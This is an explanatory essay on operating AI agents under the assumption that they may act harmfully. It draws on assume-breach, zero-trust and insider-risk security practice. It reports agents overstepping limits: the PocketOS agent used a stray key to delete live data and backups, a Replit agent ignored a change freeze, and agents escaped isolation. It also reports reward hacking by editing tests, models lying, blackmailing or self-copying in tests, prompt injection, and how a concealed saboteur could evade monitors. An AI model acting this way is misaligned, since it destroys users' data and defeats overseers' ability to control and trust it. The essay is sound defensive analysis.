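# Operating AI systems on the assumption that they may act harmfully

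## What it means to design for possible misbehaviour

Designing for possible misbehaviour means setting up an AI system so that, if it acts harmfully, the harm stays small and people can notice it, stop it and repair it. Organisations that work this way limit what the system can reach, check what it does and keep a means of switching it off, even though it behaves well almost all the time. The practice comes from computer security, where engineers have long built networks as if an intruder were already inside, a doctrine called *assume breach*. It matters for AI because companies now connect AI systems to their own files, servers and accounts, and let them work with little supervision.

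### Models, tools and agents

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input and produces an output. It learns its behaviour from data instead of having developers write it line by line, which is one reason they cannot always predict what it will do. The models discussed here are mostly large language models, which take in text and produce text. A chatbot is little more than such a model with a text box. It can mislead people, sometimes badly, but a person has to act on its answer before a file changes or a payment goes out.

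An *AI agent* is a model connected to tools, which are any software that the model's output can trigger, such as a command line, a web browser, an email account or a database link. Ordinary software called scaffolding connects the model to the tools. When the model produces a request to run a command, the scaffolding runs it and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next request. This loop can repeat many times without anyone reading the requests or the results.

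The US standards institute NIST gives much the same account in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding that equips it with tools. It limits its enquiry to systems that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". This is a good criterion because it concerns a system's effects rather than the model's ability, and the same model can power both a chatbot and an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act, with direct effects on the systems they connect to.

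Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* retells an account by Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software where mistakes should not reach customers. When it ran into a problem with its login credentials, it found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a block of cloud storage belonging to the live customer database. The deletion took nine seconds, went ahead without confirmation from anyone, and also erased the backups. Some rental firms could not find the records of people who had come to collect a car. The cloud provider, Railway, later said that it had restored the data. A chatbot that made the same mistake would have printed a bad suggestion, which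 an engineer might or might not have followed.

### The premise and what it leaves open

The *misbehaviour assumption* is the design premise that a model may at some point act harmfully. Organisations that adopt it have to work out how they would be affected if the model did, but they don't have to predict whether it will. Government advice already takes this form. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with five other cyber security agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, concludes that organisations "should assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly" and plan accordingly, putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The advice applies until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature.

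Designing for possible misbehaviour means building in safeguards against harm an AI system might cause, just as architects put fire doors in buildings that may never burn. These safeguards don't imply that anyone expects the system to cause harm or thinks it has bad intentions. Designers also don't need to know why a system would misbehave, since the same safeguard can limit harm from a mistake and from a deliberate act. A long record without incidents is not a reason to disable a safeguard, although it may be a reason not to add another.

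The comparison fails in one respect, because fire does not look for a way round the door, whereas an agent working hard at a task may try one route after another until one works. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several American universities and other organisations, treats the model as both an "untrusted component" and a possible attacker of the barriers around it. The core of an operating system must similarly cope with whatever requests a hostile program sends it.

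In security, calling a component "untrusted" means that the safety of the whole system must not depend on that component behaving properly. Operating systems treat ordinary programs this way, even a calculator, without implying that they are malicious. The paper describes its stance as one that "neither assumes nor excludes" misalignment in the model. It still treats good behaviour as useful, because a model that resists manipulation and mostly does as its users intend leaves the other defences with less to do. But those defences should hold even when the model misbehaves.

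Designing for possible misbehaviour requires at least the judgement that the chance of a model acting harmfully is too large to ignore, given what the model can access. A designer who was certain that a model could never act harmfully would have no reason to guard against it. This judgement is much weaker than the belief that the model is hostile, so people who disagree sharply about what models want, or whether they want anything, can approve the same design.

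The PocketOS case shows why it helps to design safeguards without first settling an agent's motives. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it produced the sentence that gave the Live Science article its title, then said it had guessed, failed to check, and run a destructive action that nobody had requested. This apparent confession is weak evidence about why anything happened because, as Live Science points out, such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation. An operator could spend a long time trying to establish the agent's motives before deciding on its access, while an engineer can find out in an afternoon whether a key left in a stray file could open the live database.

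### Some terms

*Misalignment* means that a model pursues goals, or acts in ways, that its developers or operators did not intend. It need not involve anything sinister, since an agent can follow an instruction literally and still defeat its purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible that switches off security updates because they require a restart.

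A closely related behaviour is *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests advanced models, describes models that tried, often successfully, to raise their scores by changing the tests or the scoring code. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes the behaviour continuing in agents that write the expected answers directly into their programs to pass automated tests, sometimes despite instructions not to. Anyone who uses coding agents will be familiar with this kind of bad work, which passes the tests.

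In *prompt injection*, an outsider hides instructions in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a stranger's email that contains hidden instructions for the user's email agent to gather sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The model may have no unwelcome goals of its own, but it has failed to distinguish the attacker's instructions from its user's.

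A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside it. The *vendor* is the company that develops a model or sells access to it, and the *operator* is the organisation that deploys the model and decides what the model can access. In the PocketOS case, the vendors were Anthropic, which made the model, and the maker of Cursor, which sold the agent built on it. PocketOS was the operator. One company can be both vendor and operator, as when an AI developer runs its own agents on its own servers. *AI control* is a research field concerned with whether a deployment would stay safe even if its model were trying to cause harm.

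These causes require different fixes to the model, but they can look the same to the operator. An agent might delete a database because it misread an instruction, pursued a higher score or followed instructions in a stranger's email, and the data is lost in each case. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore aims to block prohibited actions "regardless of their cause", and an operator can start taking precautions before anyone has diagnosed the cause.

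### A company with coding agents

A hypothetical software company runs coding agents that take 1,000,000 actions a year, such as opening a file, running a test, installing a package or changing a setting. That is about 2,700 a day, more than anyone at the company will read carefully. The agents can reach the company's code, its test systems and its customer database.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100,000 of the agents' actions is harmful. If the company's agents take a million actions a year, ten of them will be harmful. How much damage these do depends largely on what they affect. Engineers can usually restore damaged code from its saved history and rebuild a broken test system. They may be able to restore a deleted customer database if the backups survive, but they cannot make leaked customer data private again.

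The company could rely on the agents' good conduct. It would pick a well-regarded model, write rules into its instructions (leave customer data alone, ask before deleting anything) and give the agents a senior engineer's access so they can get the most done. This design has some merit, since it is cheap and quick to set up, nothing goes wrong on most days, and better training does make models harder to lead into misbehaviour.

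Written rules are weak because they reach the model as more input, so whether they hold depends on the same program whose failure they are meant to prevent. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the PocketOS agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. A year earlier, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes while trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent still deleted a live database containing data on more than 1,200 executives. Both accounts rest largely on what the aggrieved customers posted online, and two cases cannot show how often such rules fail, but they do show that a written prohibition can fail when the operator most needs it.

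Or the company could limit the harm the agents could do if they misbehaved. It keeps the same model and written rules, but the agents now work in a sandbox that has a copy of the code and the test systems and no key to the customer database. When a task requires customer records, the agents get fictional ones. A person or a separate check must approve the agents' changes before they reach the live product, and the backups are kept under an account that the agents cannot use.

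Suppose an agent repeats the PocketOS mistake. It hits a credentials problem and searches for a key, but the one it finds opens only the test storage. The agent deletes that storage, and somebody loses a morning rebuilding the test system. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same comparison for prompt injection, saying that an attack that achieves little against a tightly sandboxed agent with narrow permissions could expose data or make unauthorised changes to systems if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials.

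The second design has gaps too. An agent that rewrites a test so that broken code passes is using only the access it ought to have, and no sandbox will catch it, so the company needs something that inspects the work. The design also shifts the company's trust to the sandbox, the store of keys and the check before release, which now have to work. Security engineers call such parts the *trusted computing base*. They can fail as well. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI got out of their isolation and into the systems of both OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face.

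The limits also hinder the work. Some faults show up only in real customer data, which the agents can no longer see, and checks before release take up somebody's time. So the company has to decide when the assumption is justified. Agents that only read public documentation may hardly need these precautions, while agents with a route to customer records need more of them. The company also has to consider how much money the precautions require, how much delay they cause, and what work they stop the agents from doing. Finally, it has to distinguish these precautions from distrust of the vendor. A company can think its vendor honest and competent and still keep the database key out of the agents' reach. It can also worry about what the vendor does with the code it receives, which a sandbox around the agents would not address.

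## What security practice already assumes about intruders and insiders

People who protect computer networks and people who guard nuclear weapons both plan for harm from someone already inside. Network engineers plan for an intruder who got past the defences, while weapons officers plan for a colleague who is authorised to be there. An AI agent is more like the colleague, since its operator gives it access on purpose. But most of the technical limits that operators now put on agents began as precautions against intruders.

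### How engineers came to expect intruders

In 1990 a company could assume that anyone who opened one of its files was an employee using a company machine in a company building. Weinert (2019), in *Zero Hype*, recalls setting up office networks at that time, when firms left shared files open to everybody inside. After companies connected those networks to the internet, they protected them with a firewall but left the inside nearly as open as before. Ward and Beyer (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, compare this arrangement to a medieval castle with a moat and a single guarded gate. An attacker who got past the firewall could move freely through the network.

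By 2010 US officials were saying openly that attackers got past their defences. Debora Plunkett, who ran the part of the National Security Agency (NSA) that protects secret government networks, told a forum that December that the agency had to build its systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in". Fox News reported that Plunkett expected the best attackers to go unnoticed and described using audits and sensors to find them inside the network. Mike McConnell, a former head of the agency, told the same forum that an inspection had found no important computer system free of intruders. By then McConnell worked for Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy with a commercial interest in the subject. eWeek described the NSA as taking "old advice", so the idea was older than the speech.

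The NSA's *Operating on a Compromised Network*, from July 2014, covers the period after administrators have removed every infection they can find but still can't be sure they found them all. Under its guidance, staff move sensitive conversations to phones on a separate network, because the intruder may be reading their email. Administrators take the most valuable files off the network, label backups from the suspect period as risky, and restore from those backups only on an isolated network. The NSA classed 17 of its 33 measures as ones every network should use all the time, such as keeping central logs and denying administrators' accounts email and internet access. It also warned that an excessive response could remove functions that people's lives depend on.

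Microsoft dates its own Assume Breach strategy to 2009 and told customers about it in *Red Teaming* in November 2014. iTnews' *At Microsoft, red and blue hacker teams battle to control infrastructure* reports how John Walton, a security manager for Office 365, explained the change at a conference in Sydney. His group had spent most of its money on preventing breaches and needed to work out what to do after one. Staff began by talking through imaginary attacks. The group then set up a red team to attack Microsoft's systems and a blue team to defend them.

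Nobody tells the blue team whether an attack is a drill, so the team treats every attack as real until it can trace it to the red team. Afterwards the teams compare lists of what the attackers did and what the defenders noticed, and Walton closes the gaps between them first. The group also measures how long detection and recovery take. Walton wanted recovery within hours or days and considered months a failure.

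In 2016 Microsoft added a green team to fix weaknesses that kept coming back. One was passwords and keys left in source code, which the red team would find and use to get into other systems. The PocketOS agent got into the live storage in much the same way, with a key from an unrelated file.

Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) disclosed that attackers had stolen the company's intellectual property in an attack it detected in mid-December 2009. Google later changed its network to a design called BeyondCorp, which gives a laptop plugged in at a Google desk no more access than one in a coffee shop. When an engineer opens the company's code-review tool, a gateway checks that Google manages the laptop, that the person belongs to the engineering group, and that Google's current level of trust in both the laptop and the engineer is high enough for that tool. The gateway repeats these checks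 on every request, so a laptop that falls behind on security updates can lose access in the middle of the day.

Google had both security and productivity reasons for adopting BeyondCorp. *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a web page about BeyondCorp, links the redesign to the 2009 attack, and Google Cloud (2021) also dates its start to 2009. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) dates Google's realisation that the old model was failing to 2011, and lists productivity before security. Staff were working from homes, hotels and planes, and the software they needed to connect to the office network got in their way. A company with only the security reason might have found the effort harder to accept, since the basics alone took Google several years.

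Ward and Beyer describe how Google introduced the limits with software that first recorded which traffic the new rules would have blocked, while letting it through. Google then turned on blocking only for people who would lose less than 0.01% of their traffic. An operator could usefully test limits on its agents in the same way before enforcing them.

The general name for such designs is *zero trust*, which means checking every request for access, wherever in the network it comes from. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, coined the term in 2010. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by NIST as SP 800-207, set out the principles for US government agencies and gave them common terms for planning and buying such systems. It compares the older approach to an airport, where everyone who has passed the security check is considered safe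 and can move freely around the departure area. Zero trust puts the check as close as possible to each thing worth protecting, which leaves little area to move freely in.

### Why plan for prevention to fail

The case for assume breach starts with the fact that even defences that stop nearly every attack will probably fail if they face enough of them. Suppose a company faces 100 serious attacks a year and has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If the company improves its defences until they stop 99.9 per cent, the yearly chance falls to about 10 per cent. That improvement is worthwhile, but the chance of at least one breach over ten years is still about 63 per cent. Microsoft's *Lessons Learned* reaches the same conclusion without the numbers, recommending that organisations keep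 trying to prevent breaches while assuming that one has happened or soon will.

Once an intruder gets in, the damage depends largely on what they can reach and how long they have. Separate checks on each system limit what they can reach, so someone who steals a receptionist's password gets the receptionist's files but not the payroll. Monitoring shortens the time they have. The two measures work better together, because an intruder who has to get through several barriers gives defenders several chances to notice.

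Recovery plans need rehearsal because they fail for mundane reasons. A backup that nobody has tried to restore may turn out to be useless, and people who have never handled an emergency can lose hours finding out who is allowed to shut down which systems. *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper* (Shinder, 2016) describes Microsoft practising response, forensics and recovery for this reason, alongside continuous monitoring.

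This reasoning applies whether or not the harm comes from an outsider. The hypothetical software company in the previous section, with its ten harmful actions a year, could use all of it.

Surprisingly few measurements support the argument. Rose and colleagues expected a properly built zero trust system to improve on firewalls, but acknowledged that nobody had yet developed measures of its success. After inviting suppliers to present their products, they also judged the market too immature for widespread adoption. Walton's drills measure the right things, time to detect and time to recover, but Walton gave no before-and-after figures. Ward and Beyer report migrating large groups of Google staff with no effect on productivity, which is evidence about how much the change disrupted work, not about its effect on intrusions.

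Microsoft and Google also sell cloud services and related security products. Weinert, who worked at Microsoft, acknowledged that marketing had made the meaning of "zero trust" less clear by 2019. Nearly every stand at that year's RSA security trade show advertised it, and an analyst told Weinert that "Zero-Trust-washing" had begun. When Weinert asked audiences who felt confident that they knew what the term meant, it was a good result if 5 per cent raised their hands. Weinert also warned that nobody can buy zero trust as a product and that trusting nothing at all is impossible.

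Better evidence would be hard to get. Companies rarely know about the attacks that a limit stopped, and early adopters of zero trust probably have larger security budgets anyway, so a simple comparison would overstate its benefits. The NSA had no product to sell, but its guidance is expert advice, not a measurement. An operator can verify whether a particular limit holds. If it does, the operator has good reason to expect less damage, but much less reason to believe anyone's figure for how much a whole programme will save.

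### People who are allowed to be there

Zero trust may not stop someone from misusing access that an account is allowed to have, and this gap matters a great deal for AI agents. Rose and colleagues give the example of an attacker who has the password and laptop of someone in human resources. The attacker may still be able to open the employee database, because the account is allowed to open it, whoever is using it. A leak under way when Plunkett spoke illustrated the gap. WikiLeaks had just begun publishing US diplomatic cables, and officials believed the source was Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst with authorised access to classified files.

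*Insider risk* is the chance that someone with authorised access does harm, on purpose or by mistake. Organisations that handle dangerous or valuable things have long dealt with it, mostly by making sure that nobody can do the most serious harm alone. Under the two-person rule for US nuclear weapons, two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is with a weapon, and each must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong.

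Finance departments separate duties for the same reason. The clerk who enters a payment cannot approve it, and somebody else checks the accounts against the bank statement. Nick Leeson, who traded for Barings Bank in Singapore, also ran the office that recorded and settled the trades, so he could hide losses, which grew until the bank collapsed in 1995. Terry Childs, the principal network engineer for the city of San Francisco, was able to deny the city administrative control over parts of its network.

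In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security, collected lessons from many such cases, including the 1984 murder of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi by two of her bodyguards. They warn managers not to assume that serious insider problems happen only in other organisations, or that background checks will solve them. They found that colleagues often miss or explain away warning signs, and that staff often don't follow security rules that managers believe are in force. They also advise against relying on any single measure, and against forgetting insiders who do harm unintentionally.

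These rules constrain honest staff all the time, and nearly all staff are honest. The rules don't accuse anyone, because they apply to the job rather than the person. Even the most trusted officer on a base needs a second person, so requiring one isn't an insult. A rule aimed at particular people would be, and controls that staff see as a sign of suspicion can demotivate them. The rules also protect staff. Microsoft runs background checks on its red team and records everything the team does, which Walton said was for the team's safety as well as the company's. If customer data went missing during a drill, the recordings could clear the people who hadn't taken it.

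### Should a model count as an insider?

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (June 2026) proposed that the US government extend its insider-risk programmes to AI models in high-stakes work. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Their memorandum says that models run on classified military networks and that more than 1.3 million people use GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform.

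Pistillo and colleagues base their argument on the government's definition of an insider, which requires authorised access to something important and an action that can damage national security, "wittingly or unwittingly". Models now have such access. In tests, researchers have seen models leak information, attempt blackmail, sabotage work and try to copy themselves elsewhere, and some have lied about what they did. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a model's behaviour in an artificial, adversarial test does not show how it will behave in use. Their argument does not depend on this, because the definition also covers honest mistakes. However, most of the existing rules define an insider as a person, so the programmes may not cover a model that has the same access as a human employee.

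The insider risk from models has been described as "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. This is right about the damage. A leaked cable does the same harm whoever leaked it, and a model with an analyst's access can leak whatever the analyst can. That is enough to justify giving the model no more access than its work requires, recording what it does and being ready to cut it off.

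Google's engineers have reached a similar position. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a system that decides separately whether to allow each action by a person or an AI agent, whereas older systems granted either one access to a whole application. InfoQ (2026) quotes one of the system's designers as recalling that checking every action had seemed like "overkill" until millions of agents joined the company's workforce. The paper reports that early versions detect misuse of access better, but it gives no figures.

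The definition is loose, however. It also covers a badly written backup script, which has authorised access and can destroy files unwittingly, though nobody would include one in an insider-risk programme. A model differs because it can find its own way to a result, including ways that nobody planned for. The definition therefore brings models within the scope of insider-risk work, but it doesn't show that methods that work on people will work on models. Pistillo and colleagues partly concede this. They suggest that models may pose a higher risk than staff because no programme covers them yet, and they ask the government to adapt its measures, which would hardly be necessary if the two risks were the same.

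The memorandum recommends testing models under adversarial conditions in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that prevent harm even when the testing and monitoring fail. Apollo itself does this kind of testing, which is a reason to look for agreement from elsewhere. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked work on AI security. Participants ranked better permission systems for agents third in importance. They ranked research on how an AI system might attack the computers it runs on fifth for value for money, but not among the ten most important priorities. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services. Still, the ranking suggests that people can agree on limiting what agents may do without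 agreeing that agents might attack the computers they run on.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Much of insider-risk practice relies on detecting and influencing people's motives. The US government vets staff both before and after trusting them with secrets, and it encourages managers to step in when someone seems to be heading towards a harmful act. Colleagues may notice debts or a grudge over a missed promotion. The prospect of losing a career or going to prison also gives most people a reason to stop. A model has no career to lose and no debts, so its operator has neither this deterrent nor the usual warning signs.

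A model can also be talked into things by methods that usually would not work on a person. Rose and colleagues warned of a threat very close to prompt injection in 2020, before anyone was running agents like today's. A background check on the agent would not help much against this, because the bad intention is the attacker's.

The two-person rule offers less protection when both reviewers are copies of one model. Suppose two human reviewers each miss one harmful change in ten, for unrelated reasons. Both will miss the same change about once in a hundred. If two copies of a model also miss one in ten, but share a blind spot and always miss the same changes, one in ten still gets through and the second review catches nothing the first missed. People are not fully independent either, since they train together and sometimes conspire, as Gandhi's guards did. But a thousand employees are very unlikely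 to make the same bad decision at the same time, while a thousand copies of a model might well do so if they share a fault and read the same misleading document. For planning purposes, the copies are closer to one insider with the access of a thousand employees.

The problem is worse with AI agents because they can act so quickly. Pistillo and colleagues note that some human spies hid their activities for decades, which gave investigators a long time to catch them. The PocketOS agent did its damage in nine seconds, so an operator cannot count on noticing a change in behaviour and intervening in time.

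Operators can examine and correct a model in ways that no employer could with a person such as Robert Hanssen, the senior FBI official who passed counterintelligence secrets to a foreign power. They can put the model in the same tempting situation a thousand times, then change one detail and repeat the test, without the model remembering earlier attempts. They can record every command it issues. When they find a fault, they can go back to an earlier version, and the vendor can retrain the model and correct every copy at once.

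This advantage depends on the tests resembling the work. Apollo Research has warned elsewhere that a model's awareness of being evaluated can undermine security assessments. Employees, similarly, tend to behave well while on probation. Retraining is also a problem because the new version may have faults that the old one lacked. An operator that tests a model in March and receives an update in April is, in effect, giving an untested new employee the access granted to the previous one. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want the government to keep checking a model's reliability for as long as it is in use, whereas a buyer might check only once, at the time of purchase.

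## Which kind of misbehaviour to plan for

People who set up AI agents cautiously often say they are planning for the worst case, but they mean different things by it. One engineer may be thinking of an agent that misreads an instruction on the day the backups fail, and another of an agent that does damage on purpose and hides it. A design that handles mistakes well can be nearly useless against sabotage. In *Schneider on Security*, the computer scientist Fred Schneider advises engineers to decide which threats to plan for before designing defences, because otherwise they may defend against the wrong adversary.

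### Five assumptions, from mistakes to sabotage

It helps to rank the possible assumptions by how many precautions each one defeats, since the damage can be equally bad at every level.

The mildest assumption is that the agent makes honest mistakes. Such an agent fails more often on unfamiliar or confusing tasks, whether or not anyone is watching, and the logs record its mistakes along with everything else it does. Most ordinary precautions work, including backups, tests and a second reader. Looking for bad intentions is useless because there are none, and telling the agent to be careful helps little.

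Outsiders can manipulate an agent wherever it reads material that strangers can write, such as web pages and incoming email. The Frontier Model Forum accordingly treats agents that deal with the public as more exposed to untrusted input, while agents inside an organisation can pose insider threats. An attacker can choose the moment and try again, so a low failure rate on ordinary tasks is little evidence that an agent will resist manipulation. Written rules don't help much because, as Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan point out in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), language models have no mechanism for marking which parts of their input carry authority. A second model that screens the material has the same weakness.

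Reward hacking can happen without an attacker, so screening incoming email does not help. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) traces the problem to the objective that developers specify, which is usually a stand-in for what they want, because human goals are hard to express mathematically. If an agent hacks its reward, its work will look best where somebody measures it. Tests that the agent can read or change lose much of their value, and so do comparisons of agents based on those tests. The company needs tests that the agent never sees, or people who try the product.

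An agent that pursues its task recklessly becomes dangerous when something blocks it. After a refused request or a failed login, it looks for another route, as the PocketOS agent did. Trouble will therefore cluster around denied permissions, so operators have good reason to keep records of them. Operators who plan for this kind of agent can't rely on a barrier that works only while nobody tests it, such as a powerful key in an obscure file, and written prohibitions look weak too. Logs remain useful because the agent isn't hiding what it does.

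The most severe assumption is that a model causes harm deliberately and conceals it. It would behave well whenever it was likely to be caught, so a clean record, its own reports and any test it could recognise as a test would be weak evidence that it was safe. It would save its harmful actions for the cases that reviewers handle worst. Logs would be reliable only if the model could not alter them, and a review by another copy of the model would provide very little assurance, since the copy might have the same aim. Limits on access would still work as long as the model could not get round them.

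Preparing for sabotage doesn't always cover milder problems. If a company hides the details of its checks so that a hostile agent can't plan around them, its honest agents may make more mistakes because they don't know what the checks require.

### Random failures and failures that something looks for

The kind of misbehaviour a company assumes greatly affects how much protection it gets from combining checks. As with the paired reviewers in the previous section, two checks that each miss 10 per cent of harmful changes together miss 1 per cent if their misses are independent, but 10 per cent if they always miss the same ones.

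Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the overlap:

shared misses = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. When both rates are 10 per cent, the formula gives 1 per cent plus ρ times 9 per cent, which is the 1 per cent above when ρ is 0 and the 10 per cent when ρ is 1.

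Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlation for 15 openly available models judging whether claims were true. They read each model's verdict from its internal activity as well as from its written answers. With one method of reading the internal activity, the correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. At those values, the company's two checks would together miss 4.2 and 3.3 per cent of harmful changes respectively, about four and three times as many as they would if their errors were independent.

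Switching families also barely changed the outcome that matters, the share of false claims that both models accepted. It fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with that method and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another. A company choosing a second model as a checker should probably care more about its accuracy than about who made it. But judging factual claims is very different from reviewing code, so the percentages themselves may not apply to code review.

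Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers from 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when two models were both wrong on a legal question, they gave the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models tested was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

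All of these figures describe unintentional mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful changes an agent could make, and ten of them would get past both checks. An agent that makes one of the 1,000 at random by accident will get through 1 per cent of the time, but an agent or attacker that knows which ten to use will get through the same checks nearly every time.

An actor without that knowledge can still keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is about 95 per cent. But if the company stops the agent and investigates after the first rejected attempt, the actor gets only one try and the chance stays at 1 per cent. The company's response to a caught attempt can therefore matter more than a small improvement in the checks.

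None of this requires malice. In *Optimization Amplifies* (2018), Scott Garrabrant gives the example of a random number drawn from a standard bell curve. One such number has less than a 0.01 per cent chance of exceeding 4, but the largest of a million almost certainly will. He argues that any strong search makes small probabilities large, whether or not the search is hostile. A coding agent that keeps rewriting a program until the tests pass is also searching for whatever the tests miss. Of the five assumptions, only honest error can be treated as random failure, and even honest errors may overlap.

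### Reasons for assuming the worst

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) that people have several distinct reasons for assuming the worst and often confuse them. Each reason calls for a different answer to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched. For example, a manager at the software company might say it is far-fetched that a coding agent would search for the key to the backups.

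One reason is that something is optimising against you. Shlegeris imagines ten clever people checking the proposed actions of an AI system with hostile goals, and expects the system to find a harmful action that they miss. An engineer relying on this reason can agree that hunting for the key would be very odd for an agent to do at random, but then has to say who or what is selecting for odd actions that work. The manager can rebut the engineer by showing that nothing is selecting for them, that no route to the key exists, or that any route is too hard to find.

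Another reason is that most of the possibilities are bad, even though nothing is aiming for a bad one. Some researchers think that most of the models training could produce would be misaligned. The proportion of bad possibilities matters here in a way that it doesn't against an opponent. If half the possible models were fine, training would have an even chance of producing a fine one, whereas blocking half of an opponent's routes achieves little. The right answer to the manager is to deny that the scenario is far-fetched and argue about how common it is.

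In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope objects to borrowing too much from computer security, arguing that training has no adversary comparable to a hacker and that people manage most things, including raising children, without a security mindset. Shlegeris agrees that the training process isn't trying to harm anyone. But a trained model still might, and an agent that reads strangers' email may well face an adversary however it was trained.

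Designers may also assume the worst because they want a general solution. Cryptographers design for an eavesdropper who reads every message, although usually nobody is listening, because a method that survives constant eavesdropping also works in easier conditions. An engineer with this aim can agree with the manager that a hostile agent is unlikely and still plan for one. Keeping the backup key in a separate account protects the backups from a confused agent as well as a hostile one, so the pessimistic assumption is useful even if no agent ever turns hostile. The assumption stops being useful if it makes the problem impossible to solve.

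Some people concentrate on bad scenarios because they expect their effort to make the most difference there. Shlegeris models the chance of success as an S-shaped (logistic) curve, on which progress helps most when success and failure are about equally likely. Work that raises a 50 per cent chance of success to 60 per cent would raise a 1 per cent chance only to about 1.5 per cent, and a 99 per cent chance to about 99.3 per cent. Optimists should therefore work on situations somewhat worse than they expect, and pessimists on situations somewhat better. If the company already handles ordinary mistakes well, the engineer can agree with the manager that the scenario is worse than they expect, and argue that the next week's work will help most there.

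The last main reason is that many small risks add up. If there were 100 unrelated ways for an agent to reach the backups, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of happening in a year, the chance of at least one happening would be about 39 per cent. The engineer can accept that an agent will probably never use this route and still close it, along with as many of the others as the company can afford to close.

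Shlegeris credits Mary Phuong with a simpler distinction, between believing that things will go badly and choosing to work on the cases where they do. One reader complained in a review that the post lists replies without explaining what makes the reasons deeply different. Phuong's distinction provides much of that explanation. Claiming that an agent is searching for the key requires evidence about the agent, whereas designing for that case mainly requires showing that the design works and that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

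### Schneier's criticism

The security writer Schneier argued bluntly against worst-case thinking in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010). Schneier defines it as imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. People who think this way, Schneier argues, replace risk analysis with imagination and count the dangers of acting but not the benefits. They also demand proof that a disaster is impossible and treat ignorance as a reason for alarm.

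Schneier adds that the same reasoning can support opposite conclusions. A nuclear power station might melt down, but a country that doesn't build one might run short of power and fall into chaos. Evans (2012) takes up the criticism in *Nightmare Scenario* and cites the "1% doctrine" attributed to US vice president Dick Cheney as a clear example. Under this doctrine, the government should respond to a 1 per cent chance of some threats as though it were a certainty.

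In a comment under the blog version, *Worst-Case Thinking*, Lamont Granquist described a workplace that treated every software developer as certain to damage the live system because any of them might. Staff had to give partners ten days' notice of changes, even though similar ones had gone well before. The people who imagined these disasters could not be blamed if one happened, and the delays didn't count against them. A security team in charge of agents could easily fall into the same habit, since its managers will notice a leak much more readily than work the agents never did.

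One of the best replies is in Schneier's own foreword to *Security Engineering* (2001), a textbook by Ross Anderson. It distinguishes programs that must survive random faults from programs that must survive an intelligent enemy who makes them fail at the worst possible time. Engineers facing such an enemy have to imagine what it would do. This is compatible with the 2010 essay, because an enemy makes some unlikely failures likely. Schneier and Raghavan apply similar reasoning to agents, arguing that agents are exposed to hostile input by design because they have to read untrusted sources to be useful. The reply assumes that there is an enemy, so it works well for manipulation by outsiders, who certainly exist, but less well for deliberate sabotage by the model, because whether the model is an enemy is in dispute.

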